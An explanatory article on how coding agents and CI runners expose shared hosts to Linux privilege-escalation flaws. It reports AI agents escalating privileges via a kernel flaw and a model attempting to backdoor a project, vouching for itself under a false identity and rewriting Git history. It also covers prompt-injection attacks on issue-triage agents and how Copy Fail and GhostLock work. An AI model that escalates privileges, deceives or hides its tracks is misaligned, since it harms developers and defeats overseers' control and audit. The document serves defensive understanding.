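# AI coding agents, CI runners and local privilege escalation on shared hosts

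## Coding agents, CI runners and the machines they share

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands, reads the results and continues with little supervision. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing each change to a program, and a runner is the machine or process that executes these jobs. Agents and runners both execute untrusted code, code whose author or content the machine's operator has not vetted, whether a person or a model wrote it. This code usually runs under an ordinary user account with limited rights, on a computer that also runs other people's work.

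Local privilege escalation (LPE) means gaining root or kernel privileges from an ordinary account on the same machine. Whoever does this controls the computer and everything anyone is doing on it. A single automated search of the Linux kernel found 948 flaws that allow it, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026.

### Accounts, root and the kernel

Linux, the operating system of most servers, runs every program under a user account. People and many background services have accounts. The account determines which files a program can open and which other programs it can stop or inspect. An ordinary account can use its own files and whatever other users have shared with it. Root, the account with user ID 0, can read and change almost everything on the machine. Administrators use sudo to run single commands as root, normally after typing a password.

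The kernel enforces these rules. It is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privileges and serves every program on the machine. A program cannot reach the disk, the network card or another program's memory by itself. It has to request access from the kernel through a system call, for instance to open a file or a network socket, and the kernel checks the program's rights before it complies. Linux has several hundred system calls, with a great deal of code behind them. The attack surface is the privileged code that an attacker's program can reach. A flaw in that code may let an ordinary program alter something it has no right to alter, including the kernel's record of which account the program belongs to.

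Unlike a local attacker, someone breaking in over a network has no account and must find a network service that mishandles data from strangers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview produced both kinds of attack. The model wrote local privilege escalation (LPE) exploits for Linux, and one that gave root to users who had not logged in by attacking the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. A firewall may stop the FreeBSD attack, but it does nothing against LPE because the attacker's program is already running on the machine.

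On most servers an attacker has to gain that foothold first, by stealing a password or finding a hole in a website. CI systems and agent hosts provide it as part of their normal function. GitLab, whose platform stores and tests code, writes in *Security for self-managed runners* that its pipelines "enable a remote code execution service". LPE is then often the only step left before a stranger controls the whole machine.

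*Copy Fail*, a page by the automated code-auditing service Xint Code, documents a Linux flaw (CVE-2026-31431) for which that step requires only an ordinary local account. The attacker doesn't need network access or any special kernel setting. The flaw was present in kernels built from 2017 until the fix, and Xint Code confirmed it on versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE.

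### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. A program inside it sees the file tree that the container's image supplies and usually cannot see the host's other processes. The host's kernel produces this view, and the host and all its containers share that kernel. They also share what the kernel keeps in memory, such as the page cache, which holds copies of file contents. A program that takes over the kernel from inside a container has therefore taken over the host. Container escape means that code in a container gains unauthorized access to the host or to other containers.

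A virtual machine (VM) is an imitation computer that runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Software on the host, called the hypervisor, gives the VM a portion of the processor and memory and emulates its devices. System calls from programs in the VM go to the VM's own kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let a program become root within the VM, but the program needs another flaw, typically in the hypervisor, to reach the host or a neighbouring VM. The VM shares the physical hardware and the hypervisor with the host. A microVM is a small VM that starts quickly and has very few emulated devices. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon uses microVMs for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code.

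Operators often run containers inside VMs. A cloud customer may rent a VM and run fifty containers in it, all sharing the VM's kernel. On a Mac, Docker, the most common container software, runs its Linux containers inside a Linux VM. So one can tell little about a job's isolation from the fact that it runs in a VM without also knowing whose other work runs there. A multi-tenant host is a machine that runs work for several parties, called tenants, who should not be able to affect one another. Tenants may be paying customers, or just two projects in the same company.

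### From a prompt to a shell command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. Claude Code runs in a terminal on the developer's machine, under the developer's account, but the model runs elsewhere. Claude Code sends the prompt and the files it reads to Anthropic or another configured provider, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The reply may contain a command to run, such as one that installs the project's dependencies and starts its tests.

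Claude Code checks a command against its permission rules. According to University of Vermont guidance, this check happens inside the agent's own process before the command runs. Depending on the settings, the developer approves the command, a rule allows it, or a classifier reviews it.

Claude Code runs the model's proposed command in a shell on the developer's machine. By default the command runs under the developer's user account, as makandra's technical guide *Claude Code Sandbox* points out, and every program it starts inherits that account. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what typically runs at this stage, sometimes dozens of times a minute: package installation with npm, test suites, downloads and newly generated Python. These programs run on the same machine that holds the developer's source code and the SSH keys that give access to other machines. Installing a package can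 also run scripts that came with it, so a developer who approves a two-word command may be running code written by many strangers. The output goes back to the model, which proposes the next command.

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, and Claude Code prompts the user before the command contacts a new network domain. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews the domain instead. The operating system's kernel enforces the file limits on the command and its child processes. However, sandboxed commands still run under the developer's account and on the host's kernel. Some helper programs, such as the servers that connect the agent to outside tools, run on the host without these limits. Wang and Zheng treat the host kernel as trusted in Sandlock,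 a sandbox of the same general type, and exclude kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model.

The developer can put the agent on a different kernel only by moving it into a VM or using one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, which run in VMs that Anthropic manages. In a cloud session, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. Anthropic tells users to isolate any session that runs without permission prompts. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in that mode as root, so even an unattended agent starts as an ordinary user.

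Many developers appear to run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of coding-agent users ran their agents in one. The survey had 80 respondents, 68 of them agent users, recruited from Prasakis's professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech forums. As Prasakis says, the result is a rough signal, and it can't support an industry-wide figure.

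### From a pull request to a runner

A CI job can begin with a code change from someone the machine's owner has never met. On a public GitHub project, that person copies (forks) the repository, edits the code and proposes the edit as a pull request. At this point GitHub has only stored the code, not run it.

The pull request triggers a workflow, a list of jobs that the project has defined. A job's credentials depend on the event that triggered the workflow. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a workflow triggered from a fork by the ordinary pull-request event has read-only permissions and no access to secrets. A push, a comment on an issue or a pull request from a branch inside the repository can give the job the repository's secrets and a temporary credential, GITHUB_TOKEN, that may allow it to change the repository. The token expires when the job ends, but an attacker's script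 can use it within a fraction of a second.

GitHub then assigns the job to a runner, which clones the repository, installs the testing software and runs the tests with the stranger's edits included. If the runner is one of GitHub's own, it is normally a new VM, which for common Linux sizes may be in Microsoft's cloud or Amazon's. GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* states that the account there is an ordinary user with passwordless sudo. The job can therefore become root without LPE, so LPE would gain it nothing inside that VM. The protection comes from the VM's boundary and from using a new VM.

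GitHub's cheapest runner, a single-CPU type for light tasks of up to 15 minutes, is instead an unprivileged container on a shared VM. GitHub also says each container has "hypervisor level 2 isolation", so it is unclear whether jobs on the same VM share a kernel.

Many organisations operate their own runners instead, often to get particular hardware or software. A self-hosted runner may be a physical machine, a VM or a container, and GitHub does not require a clean one for each job. The operator installs the runner application, registers it with a token and usually runs it as a background service. The runner needs only outbound connections, according to Microsoft's *Explore runners*. Because it collects jobs itself, a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic does not keep them out.

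A CI job runs under the account the operator chose for the runner service. GitLab's shell executor, which runs jobs directly on the machine without a container, normally uses an account named gitlab-runner for all of them. GitLab's *The Shell executor* warns that a job can steal code from other projects on the same server. The job doesn't need to escalate its privileges to do this, because every project's jobs run as the same user. With root, it could also access the files of all other accounts and would have far more ways to remain on the machine after finishing. Some operators also let gitlab-runner control Docker so that jobs can build containers, which on an ordinary installation is close to giving it root.

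### Where agents and CI jobs run

An attacker's gains from root depend on the machine. Two of the settings below use Kubernetes, which distributes containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes places together. The table also includes metadata services, which are internal addresses where a cloud machine can get temporary credentials.

| Setting | Whose kernel runs the code | Who else uses it | Secrets that root would find |
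|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The laptop's own, unless the agent is in a VM | Normally nobody | SSH keys, access tokens, source code; the developer's account can already read most of them |
| Shared development server | The server's, under the employer's control | Colleagues and their agents | Every user's keys, tokens and unpublished code |
| Persistent self-hosted runner | The kernel of the organisation's machine | Later jobs, often from several repositories | Other jobs' secrets and code, cached credentials, SSH keys, cloud credentials from the metadata service |
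| Provider's runner in its own VM | The kernel inside that VM | Nobody inside the VM; other customers may be on the same hardware | This job's code, its token and any secrets the workflow passed to it |
| Kubernetes cluster of agent sandboxes | The node's, unless each sandbox has its own VM | Other users' or customers' agents | Files and tokens of every pod on the node, the node's own credentials |
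| Cluster that trains or evaluates agents | The worker node's, under the laboratory's control, unless each run has its own VM | Other runs and supporting services | As in the row above, plus credentials for package stores and internal services |

Xint Code's advice on which machines to patch first against Copy Fail closely follows the third column. It gives high priority to hosts with several users, container clusters, CI runners and services that run customers' code, including agent sandboxes. Servers that only one team can log into come next. Single-user laptops come last, because an attacker's program running on one already has the account that matters. That ranking suits an agent with no sandbox. If the agent runs in a sandbox that relies on the laptop's kernel, the laptop belongs higher on the list, because a kernel flaw can break the sandbox and expose the SSH keys it was meant to protect.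 Linux flaws do not carry over to the macOS kernel, and about 60% of the agent users in Prasakis's survey worked on Macs.

Persistent runners handle secrets from many jobs over time. When an organisation registers a runner for all its repositories, jobs from many of them may run on the same machine, and GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that untrusted code can compromise such a machine persistently. An attacker who controls the machine can then steal secrets from later jobs, including those of other projects. These runners also tend to have access to internal networks, which is one reason why the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, generally advises against using them for public repositories.

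In a cluster, the loss may extend well past one node, depending on the permissions the operator has set. OpenAI's technical report on an intrusion of July 2026 describes two cases at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Temporary credentials from one worker node could read that node and its pod, and Kubernetes denied requests for more. On another compromised worker, a service-account token, the credential that Kubernetes issues to a program in a pod, allowed a read-only inventory of a whole cluster. OpenAI's own research environment at the time gave each training or evaluation run a separate container, but many runs shared one credential for the internal package store. An intruder with administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster there could also reach tokens for the company's secrets store, its cloud identity service and the environment's CI platform.

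## How untrusted code comes to run as an ordinary user

Attackers need a process running on the machine before they can use a kernel flaw. Outsiders can get one by contributing code to a project, tampering with a package that the project installs, or planting text that an agent will read. A coding agent can also run harmful code that no outsider supplied.

### Pull requests from outsiders

On 3 April 2026 a one-day-old GitHub account began opening pull requests on open-source projects, including repositories of Amazon Web Services, SAP and the web framework Svelte. SafeDep's *prt-scan* (2026) counted 256 pull requests. No maintainer merged any, but several projects' CI systems ran the code, because CI normally tests a change before anyone accepts it.

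SafeDep confirmed only one compromise, of an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian. The add-on's workflow used pull_request_target, a trigger that gives a job the project's own permissions, and then fetched the attacker's version of the code. The attacker had put extra commands before the project's usual build and test commands. The job ran both and reported success, with 99.86% test coverage, and the extra commands could access two of the job's access tokens.

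The campaign's main script copied the job's credentials into the build log and queried the cloud metadata service. It then searched other processes for new secrets every two seconds for ten minutes. An ordinary user can normally read such secrets only from processes under the same account, so on a shared runner the search would find far more after a successful local privilege escalation.

Some workflows paste the names of branches and files into shell commands, so an outsider may be able to run code by hiding a command in a name, without changing a program. Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, warned in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) of an automated campaign called hackerbot-claw that used this method. Robinson advised projects to avoid pull_request_target where possible and use the ordinary pull-request trigger.

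That advice protects the project's secrets, but the stranger's code still runs on the runner, and an LPE exploit doesn't need any secrets. On a self-hosted machine with an unpatched kernel, a job that received no credentials could become root and steal other jobs' credentials.

Hostile code can also outlast the job that brought it in. GitHub lets jobs save files in a cache to speed up later jobs. In May 2026 a pull request from a fork of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, triggered a workflow that could write to the main project's cache. According to Akamai (2026), the attackers' code altered the cache, and eight hours later a maintainer's routine merge started a release job that loaded and ran the altered files. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers then published 84 malicious versions of 42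 packages in six minutes.

### Poisoned and invented packages

A poisoned package reaches machines whose owners have never dealt with the attacker. The largest such case of 2025 was Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 infected packages, with over 20 million weekly downloads combined. More than 500 GitHub users lost data, a figure Datadog considers a lower bound.

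The worm ran from a script that npm executes before installing a package. It collected passwords and keys from files, environment variables and cloud services, and posted them in public GitHub repositories. It used the victim's npm token to infect up to 100 of the victim's packages. It also registered the machine as a self-hosted runner so that the attacker could send it commands later. If it found no credentials to spread or publish with, it tried to delete the user's home directory.

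All of this works from an ordinary account, but the worm also tried to become root. MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026) lists attempts through sudo, and Docker (2025) reported an attempted container breakout. Those methods depend on permissive settings, such as passwordless sudo or access to Docker. A kernel exploit could give the worm root even on a machine where the administrator had removed both.

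Some developers tell npm not to run installation scripts. That would have stopped Shai-Hulud 2.0 at installation, but it did not stop an attack on the AsyncAPI packages in July 2026. Microsoft (2026) found that the attacker had placed the code in the packages' ordinary source files, where it ran as soon as a program loaded the package. A test suite loads most of a project's dependencies, so an agent that installs packages with scripts turned off may still run hostile code when it starts the tests. The AsyncAPI packages also carried valid signatures, because the project's real release system had built them.

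Coding agents add another route, because language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a plausible name and wait for an agent to install the package. Because the package is new, a list of known malicious packages may not include it yet. Prasakis lists these invented names among the ways malware reaches agent users.

### Text that hijacks an agent

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an AI system is supposed to treat as information. An agent asked to summarise a bug report may carry out a command written in it. If the agent has a shell, whoever wrote the bug report can use this to run programs on the agent's machine.

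On 21 December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, added a CI workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues, the public bug reports and requests on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. For *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan tested a copy of the repository with an issue title that presented installing a package as a necessary step. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and the package's own script ran during installation, before Claude could inspect it.

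The job had few permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline to its users. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and received no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour but, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026), deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials.

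On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no other change in the release. Grith.ai says the token was lost through an injected issue title. Khan thought this the most obvious path but could not confirm it.

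Cline judged that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". OpenAI used a similar setup to label issues about Codex, its coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe how they made the agent run commands in a test environment, escaped its sandbox and read GitHub tokens from the runner program's memory. OpenAI had kept these tokens out of the agent's process.

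Antipov (2026) points out in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that the public workflow used a read-only sandbox, a stricter setting than the one in the researchers' test. It therefore remains unproven that the whole attack would have worked against OpenAI. The company has since replaced the agent with a model that cannot run commands.

### Harm that needs no outsider

An agent can write harmful code by mistake. A clean-up script with a wrong path may delete a colleague's files, and a test server may accept connections from the whole network when the developer wanted only local ones. Faulty code is very unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw by accident, since an exploit has to manipulate the kernel in a precise way. The larger danger is that it gives an attacker access. For example, an agent asked to write a CI workflow could insert branch names into a shell command, creating the weakness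 described in Robinson's advisory.

Agents may also seek more privilege because it helps them finish a task. If an installation fails because only root can write to a directory, the agent might ask the developer for help, install the software somewhere else, or look for a way to become root. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents have already escalated their privileges, using the flaw CVE-2026-53362.

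An agent may also attack other people's machines. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into the project during testing. When people challenged it, the model used a false second identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's Git history, the record of who changed what. If the attempt had succeeded, other developers' runners could have executed the backdoored code as trusted code.

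### Three threat models

A threat model states whom a defence is meant to stop and what that adversary can do. Prasakis's threat model for the SideKernel sandbox assumes that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and controls everything inside the sandbox. This is a sensible assumption for choosing a sandbox, because the kernel receives the same system calls whether they originate from a criminal, an injected instruction or the model's own output. The cause matters more for the defences around the sandbox.

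**A hostile outsider** writes the code in advance and sends it through a pull request or a package. The defender can act on where the code came from, for example by holding a new contributor's job until someone has read the change, or by waiting a few days before installing new package versions. The outsider often knows little about the machine and may get only one run. This favours exploits that work on many systems without adjustment, such as Copy Fail, whose script Xint Code ran unmodified on four Linux distributions.

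**A hijacked agent** gets past checks on the code's author because the command comes from the developer's own agent, running under the developer's account. The attacker only has to write a paragraph in an issue, a web page or a package's documentation. The defender has to assume that an agent may carry out commands in any text it reads from strangers, and choose its tools and credentials accordingly. Cline and OpenAI both removed shell access from the workflows that sorted issues. An agent that fixes code needs to run it, so the defender must keep the shell and isolate it.

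**A misbehaving agent** has no outside attacker behind it, so screening packages and incoming text may find nothing wrong. The agent can read the error message after a failed attempt and keep trying other approaches for hours, and a capable model can write an exploit for the particular kernel it finds. Permission checks inside the agent's own software are weak protection if the agent is looking for ways around them. The defender needs limits that the agent cannot change and logs that it cannot edit. Mythos 5's rewriting of the Git history shows why the logs need this protection.

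### What the severity score leaves out

On most servers, attackers need an account before they can exploit an LPE flaw. This gives some protection even when the kernel is out of date, so administrators can often postpone patching local flaws. CI and agent hosts lack that protection. The April pull requests required only a new GitHub account, and in Cline's workflow an issue title could be enough.

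The usual severity rating for a local privilege escalation (LPE) flaw assumes that an attacker must first get an ordinary account on the machine. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and version 3.1 uses a short code for each property of a flaw. For a typical LPE flaw, the properties are as follows. The attacker works from the machine itself (AV:L), needs no unusual conditions (AC:L), has an ordinary account (PR:L) and doesn't depend on another person's action (UI:N). The damage stays within the authority of the flawed component (S:U, unchanged scope). The loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high (C:H, I:H and A:H).

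CVSS assigns a number to each of these values. A high loss counts as 0.56, and the three losses combine as follows:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148

Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The ease of attack is a product of a constant and the numbers for local access, low complexity, an ordinary account and no user interaction:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835

The sum is 7.708. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives **7.8**.

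A scorer may instead choose changed scope, for a flaw whose damage crosses into something under a different authority, such as the host outside a container. The impact formula then changes, and an ordinary account counts as 0.68 instead of 0.62:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012

CVSS multiplies the sum of these by 1.08, which gives 8.705, rounded up to 8.8. Both results fall in the "high" band, which ends at 8.9. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lists the same two figures for the two Linux flaws known as Dirty Frag. An attacker can use either flaw to become root, depending on the system's setup.

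Both calculations reduce the score because the attacker needs local access and an account. On a runner that accepts pull requests from anyone, the attacker can start elsewhere on the internet with no account on the machine. CVSS lets operators adjust a score to their own environment. Changing the two values to network access and no privileges, each worth 0.85, raises exploitability to 3.887 and the unchanged-scope score to 9.8, which is "critical". The published score can reasonably stay the same, since the kernel flaw still needs a local process and the runner supplies it separately, but the runner's operator has to defend against the combination.

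Even the adjusted score doesn't reflect how many people share the machine. The three losses are rated at their maximum whether root exposes one person's files or fifty customers' files.

Xint Code's patching order for Copy Fail does distinguish between machines, according to what the flaw adds on each:

| Xint Code's class | Systems | What the flaw adds |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hosts with several users, container clusters, CI runners, services that run customers' code, including agent sandboxes | A user, tenant or pull request gains root over a machine that others use |
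| Medium | Servers that only one team can log into | An intruder who has already broken in or stolen a password gains root |
| Lower | Single-user laptops and workstations | Code already running under the only user's account gains root |

Bugcrowd (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, warned readers not to be "fooled" by Copy Fail's rating of high instead of critical. It put shared CI runners and agent sandboxes in its most urgent group. It assigned ordinary priority to operators who give each tenant a dedicated host or VM, since an attacker who becomes root there gains control of fewer people's work. A CI runner's priority therefore depends on whether other tenants share its host, as well as on the code it accepts.

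### Runners that execute only colleagues' code

In many organisations, only employees can push changes to be run on the company's runners. The company knows who they are, and most of them can already read the code that root would expose. These are reasonable grounds for treating such a runner as less urgent than one serving a public project. Strangers could not send it pull requests like those of April 2026, for example.

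It depends, however, on colleagues keeping control of their accounts. On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to add a credential stealer to repositories they could change. The stealer ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). In most cases the attacker added it to an existing workflow, and usually reversed the change within minutes. The count covers only public repositories, but an attacker could do the same in a private one with a stolen account that has write access.

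Attackers can gain access to developers' accounts through malware on the developers' own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of the 978 usernames affected by the Megalodon campaign to computers infected with password-stealing software. In June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to push changes that bypassed code review and to publish infected packages, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

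If an internal project installs packages from a public registry, its runner executes strangers' code even when employees write every commit. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies the TanStack attack reached, through packages its developers had no reason to distrust.

These attackers mostly wanted credentials that the compromised job could already read, and the published accounts do not describe them using a kernel flaw. Root access would therefore give an attacker little more on a runner that serves one project and holds only that project's secrets. It would give them much more on a runner shared by the whole company, where a compromised dependency in a minor project could expose the credentials used to release the main product.

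## How a kernel flaw turns an ordinary user into root

Many organisations run agents and CI jobs under an ordinary account and count this as a security measure. It limits what the kernel will do for a program. But the kernel that enforces this limit has flaws, and an ordinary program can trigger large parts of its code.

### Why an ordinary account does not contain code

When a program makes a system call, the processor leaves the restricted mode used for ordinary programs and runs kernel code, with full privileges, on data the program supplied. A test suite may make thousands of these calls a second, even under the least privileged account on the machine.

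The kernel keeps its record of which account a program belongs to in its own memory, where programs cannot write. Nothing else on the machine checks this record, so if the account number in it becomes 0, the program is root.

*GPUBreach* (2026) shows how small a change to kernel memory can make a program root. The researchers disturbed a graphics card's memory until stored bits flipped, then used the compromised card to corrupt its driver, which runs in the kernel. This let them overwrite kernel memory four bytes at a time. They set the user ID in one program's record to 0, which gave that program root privileges, and the kernel kept running normally.

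An ordinary account is still useful because it stops a faulty clean-up script from deleting system files. It also reduces the attack surface, since the kernel rejects some requests from non-root users before running much of its code. The remaining attack surface is large because programs need files, memory, threads and usually network connections. A test suite could not run if the operator withheld all of these.

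### Memory corruption: GhostLock

Most of the Linux kernel is written in C, which leaves programmers to keep track of which memory is in use and how large each piece is. A mistake can make the kernel read or write the wrong memory. *SoK*, a February 2026 survey of kernel exploits and defences by Hu, Ding and colleagues, reports that these memory-corruption flaws make up 70% of the kernel's entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

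A recent example is GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a flaw in the kernel's code for futexes, the locks that stop two threads of a program from changing the same data at once. In *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, Whittaker (2026) traces the flaw to Linux 2.6.39.

When an urgent task has to wait for a lock, the kernel can raise the priority of the task holding the lock, and it cleans up its records when the wait ends. The Hacker News' *15 year old ghostlock flaw enables root* (2026) describes a rare case in which the kernel has to abandon a lock operation and clears the wrong task's record. This leaves the kernel with a pointer to memory it has already released for reuse, a flaw known as a use-after-free. An attacker who gets their own data into that memory can make the kernel act on it as if it were a genuine record.

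Nebula Security, the company that found GhostLock, wrote an exploit that took about five seconds on its test machine and succeeded 97% of the time. The exploit needs no special permission or unusual setting, and it escapes containers. Nebula also combined GhostLock with a Firefox flaw so that one tap on a malicious link gave full control of an Android phone. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, but a sandboxed process can still make system calls, and GhostLock needs only common ones.

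Exploits of this class are usually less dependable. The attacker has to get the right data into the right piece of memory before the kernel uses it, while other programs are also claiming and releasing memory. The layout of the kernel's memory also changes between versions and distributions, so an exploit that works on one machine may need adjusting for the next. A failed attempt can crash the machine, which ends the attacker's access and alerts the administrator. copy.fail, the website set up by Copy Fail's discoverers, puts the success rate of a typical Linux LPE exploit at 30% to 80% per attempt. This is a rough estimate from people presenting their own flaw as exceptional, and GhostLock's 97% is well above it.

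Kernel developers have added many hardening measures, which leave the flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. Some place kernel code and data at unpredictable addresses, and others check where the kernel is about to jump. Hu and colleagues compared 51 of these measures with 121 public exploits for 102 flaws. They judged 31 of the measures bypassable or obsolete, and found no defence against 23 of the 64 techniques the exploits used.

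Of 70 exploits that diverted the kernel to code of the attacker's choosing, only four could get past checks on where the kernel may jump. But all 12 exploits that overwrote the record of which account a program runs as could get past the protection for that record. An attacker needs only one route to root, so hardening that closes some routes can still leave the host vulnerable through others.

Distributions can make Nebula's GhostLock exploit harder by setting two options when they build a kernel, but neither option fixes the flaw. One varies the position of the kernel's working memory from one system call to the next, and the other restricts which helper programs the kernel may start. In Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to 10, administrators can't switch off the faulty code because it is built into every standard kernel, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation*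 (2026).

### Logic flaws

In a logic flaw, the kernel runs as its programmers wrote it, but their code allows something it should forbid. Exploiting the flaw may not involve a stale pointer or guessing a memory layout. If the same request produces the same wrong result on every machine, the attacker doesn't need luck or details of the kernel version. Hardening against memory corruption then helps little, because the signs of misuse it is designed to detect never appear.

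Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* puts four flaws from spring 2026 in this class: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and ssh-keysign-pwn. ssh-keysign-pwn lets an attacker take over a privileged program's access to its open files and read secrets such as the keys a server uses to prove its identity. The other three let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copies of files.

The boundary between the classes is blurry. *DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503)* (Tsalolikhin and Peles, 2026) describes Dirty Frag and its relatives as memory corruption, and the kernel does overwrite memory that it should not. How the overwriting happens matters more to a defender. A GhostLock exploit has to prepare the kernel's memory and then take control of the kernel. Copy Fail needs no such preparation, and the attacker never runs any code inside the kernel.

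### The page cache

Reading from a disk is far slower than reading from memory, so the kernel keeps copies of recently used file contents in the page cache. It stores them in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes each. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel identifies each page by the file it belongs to, regardless of which process asked for it. If fifty programs use the same library, they normally read the same copy.

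File permissions protect this cached copy only indirectly. The kernel checks them when a program opens a file, and refuses to open it for writing if the program's account lacks write permission. When a program makes a permitted write, the kernel changes the cached page, marks it as changed ("dirty") and later saves it to disk.

A flaw may let a program change a cached page without opening the file for writing, so the kernel never checks whether the program has write permission. If nothing marks the page as changed, the kernel never saves it to disk. The file on the disk keeps the same contents, owner, permissions and date, so a scanner that examines only the disk finds nothing wrong. Every program that reads the file through the cache receives the altered version until the kernel drops the page to free memory or the machine restarts.

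The kernel also uses the page cache when it starts a program, since a program is a file of instructions. A few programs start with root's rights no matter who launches them. Users need these for tasks such as changing their own passwords, which involves editing a file that only root may write. Anyone may run such a program, but only root may modify it, and only its code restricts the user to the permitted task. If someone alters its instructions in the page cache, the kernel starts the altered version as root.

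In this kind of attack, the attacker changes the contents of a program that the kernel's normal rules allow to run as root, and doesn't need to alter the record of who is root. Linux systems have several such programs, and according to copy.fail, any that the user can read would work, so removing one doesn't protect a machine. A restart clears the altered page from memory, but the attacker may already have used root to make lasting changes elsewhere.

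### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets an ordinary user overwrite four bytes in the cached copy of any file they can read, and repeat this elsewhere in the file. It resulted from several changes made to the kernel's encryption code over six years.

In 2011 developers added support for a longer message counter in IPsec, a standard for encrypting network traffic. The new code had to rearrange a few bytes while checking a message, and it used the caller's output buffer as temporary storage. According to Xint Code, this was harmless at the time because only the kernel's own networking code called the new code.

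In 2015 AF_ALG, the kernel's interface for encryption requests from ordinary programs, gained support for this family of methods. A program could pass in a file's contents by reference, so the encryption code worked directly on the cached pages instead of a copy. That year developers also adapted the 2011 code to a new internal interface, and it began writing four of its scratch bytes just past the end of the output. Input and output were still separate, so the stray bytes landed in the requesting program's own memory.

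The 2017 optimisation removed that separation by using a single buffer for both input and output when decrypting. The kernel copied most of the message into the buffer but attached the last part, a short code for verifying the message, by reference. If that part came from a file, the end of the writable buffer was the file's own cached page, and the kernel wrote the four stray bytes into it.

Each change was reasonable by itself, according to Xint Code, and nobody connected them for nearly nine years. InfoQ suggests that reviewers of encryption code mainly check whether the cryptography is sound, and are less likely to ask where memory came from and whether the kernel should write to it. That explanation is plausible but hard to test.

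Xint Code confirmed the flaw on four systems: Ubuntu 24.04 LTS, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. Their kernels, from the 6.12, 6.17 and 6.18 series, are all fairly recent, so the claim that the flaw affects kernels back to 2017 is based on the history of the code rather than on tests of old versions.

At least one kernel, the 6.1 long-term release, escaped the flaw, according to *Poor coordination*, a comment by the kernel developer ebiggers (2026) on the Linux news site LWN. It seems someone had accidentally removed that kernel's ability to work directly on cached pages the year before.

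Sources also disagree about the first affected version. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives 4.17, while the kernel project's own record, reproduced in Schaumann's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), gives 4.14. The project's figure is better because its record identifies the exact change that introduced the flaw, and 4.14 came out in late 2017.

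The fix undoes most of the 2017 optimisation. Input and output are separate again, so cached pages appear only in the input, which the encryption code reads but does not change. The developers said the optimisation brought "no benefit" here because input and output came from different areas of memory anyway. The project lists the fix in versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. Distributions also add fixes to older kernels without adopting the new version number, so an administrator has to check the distribution's notice.

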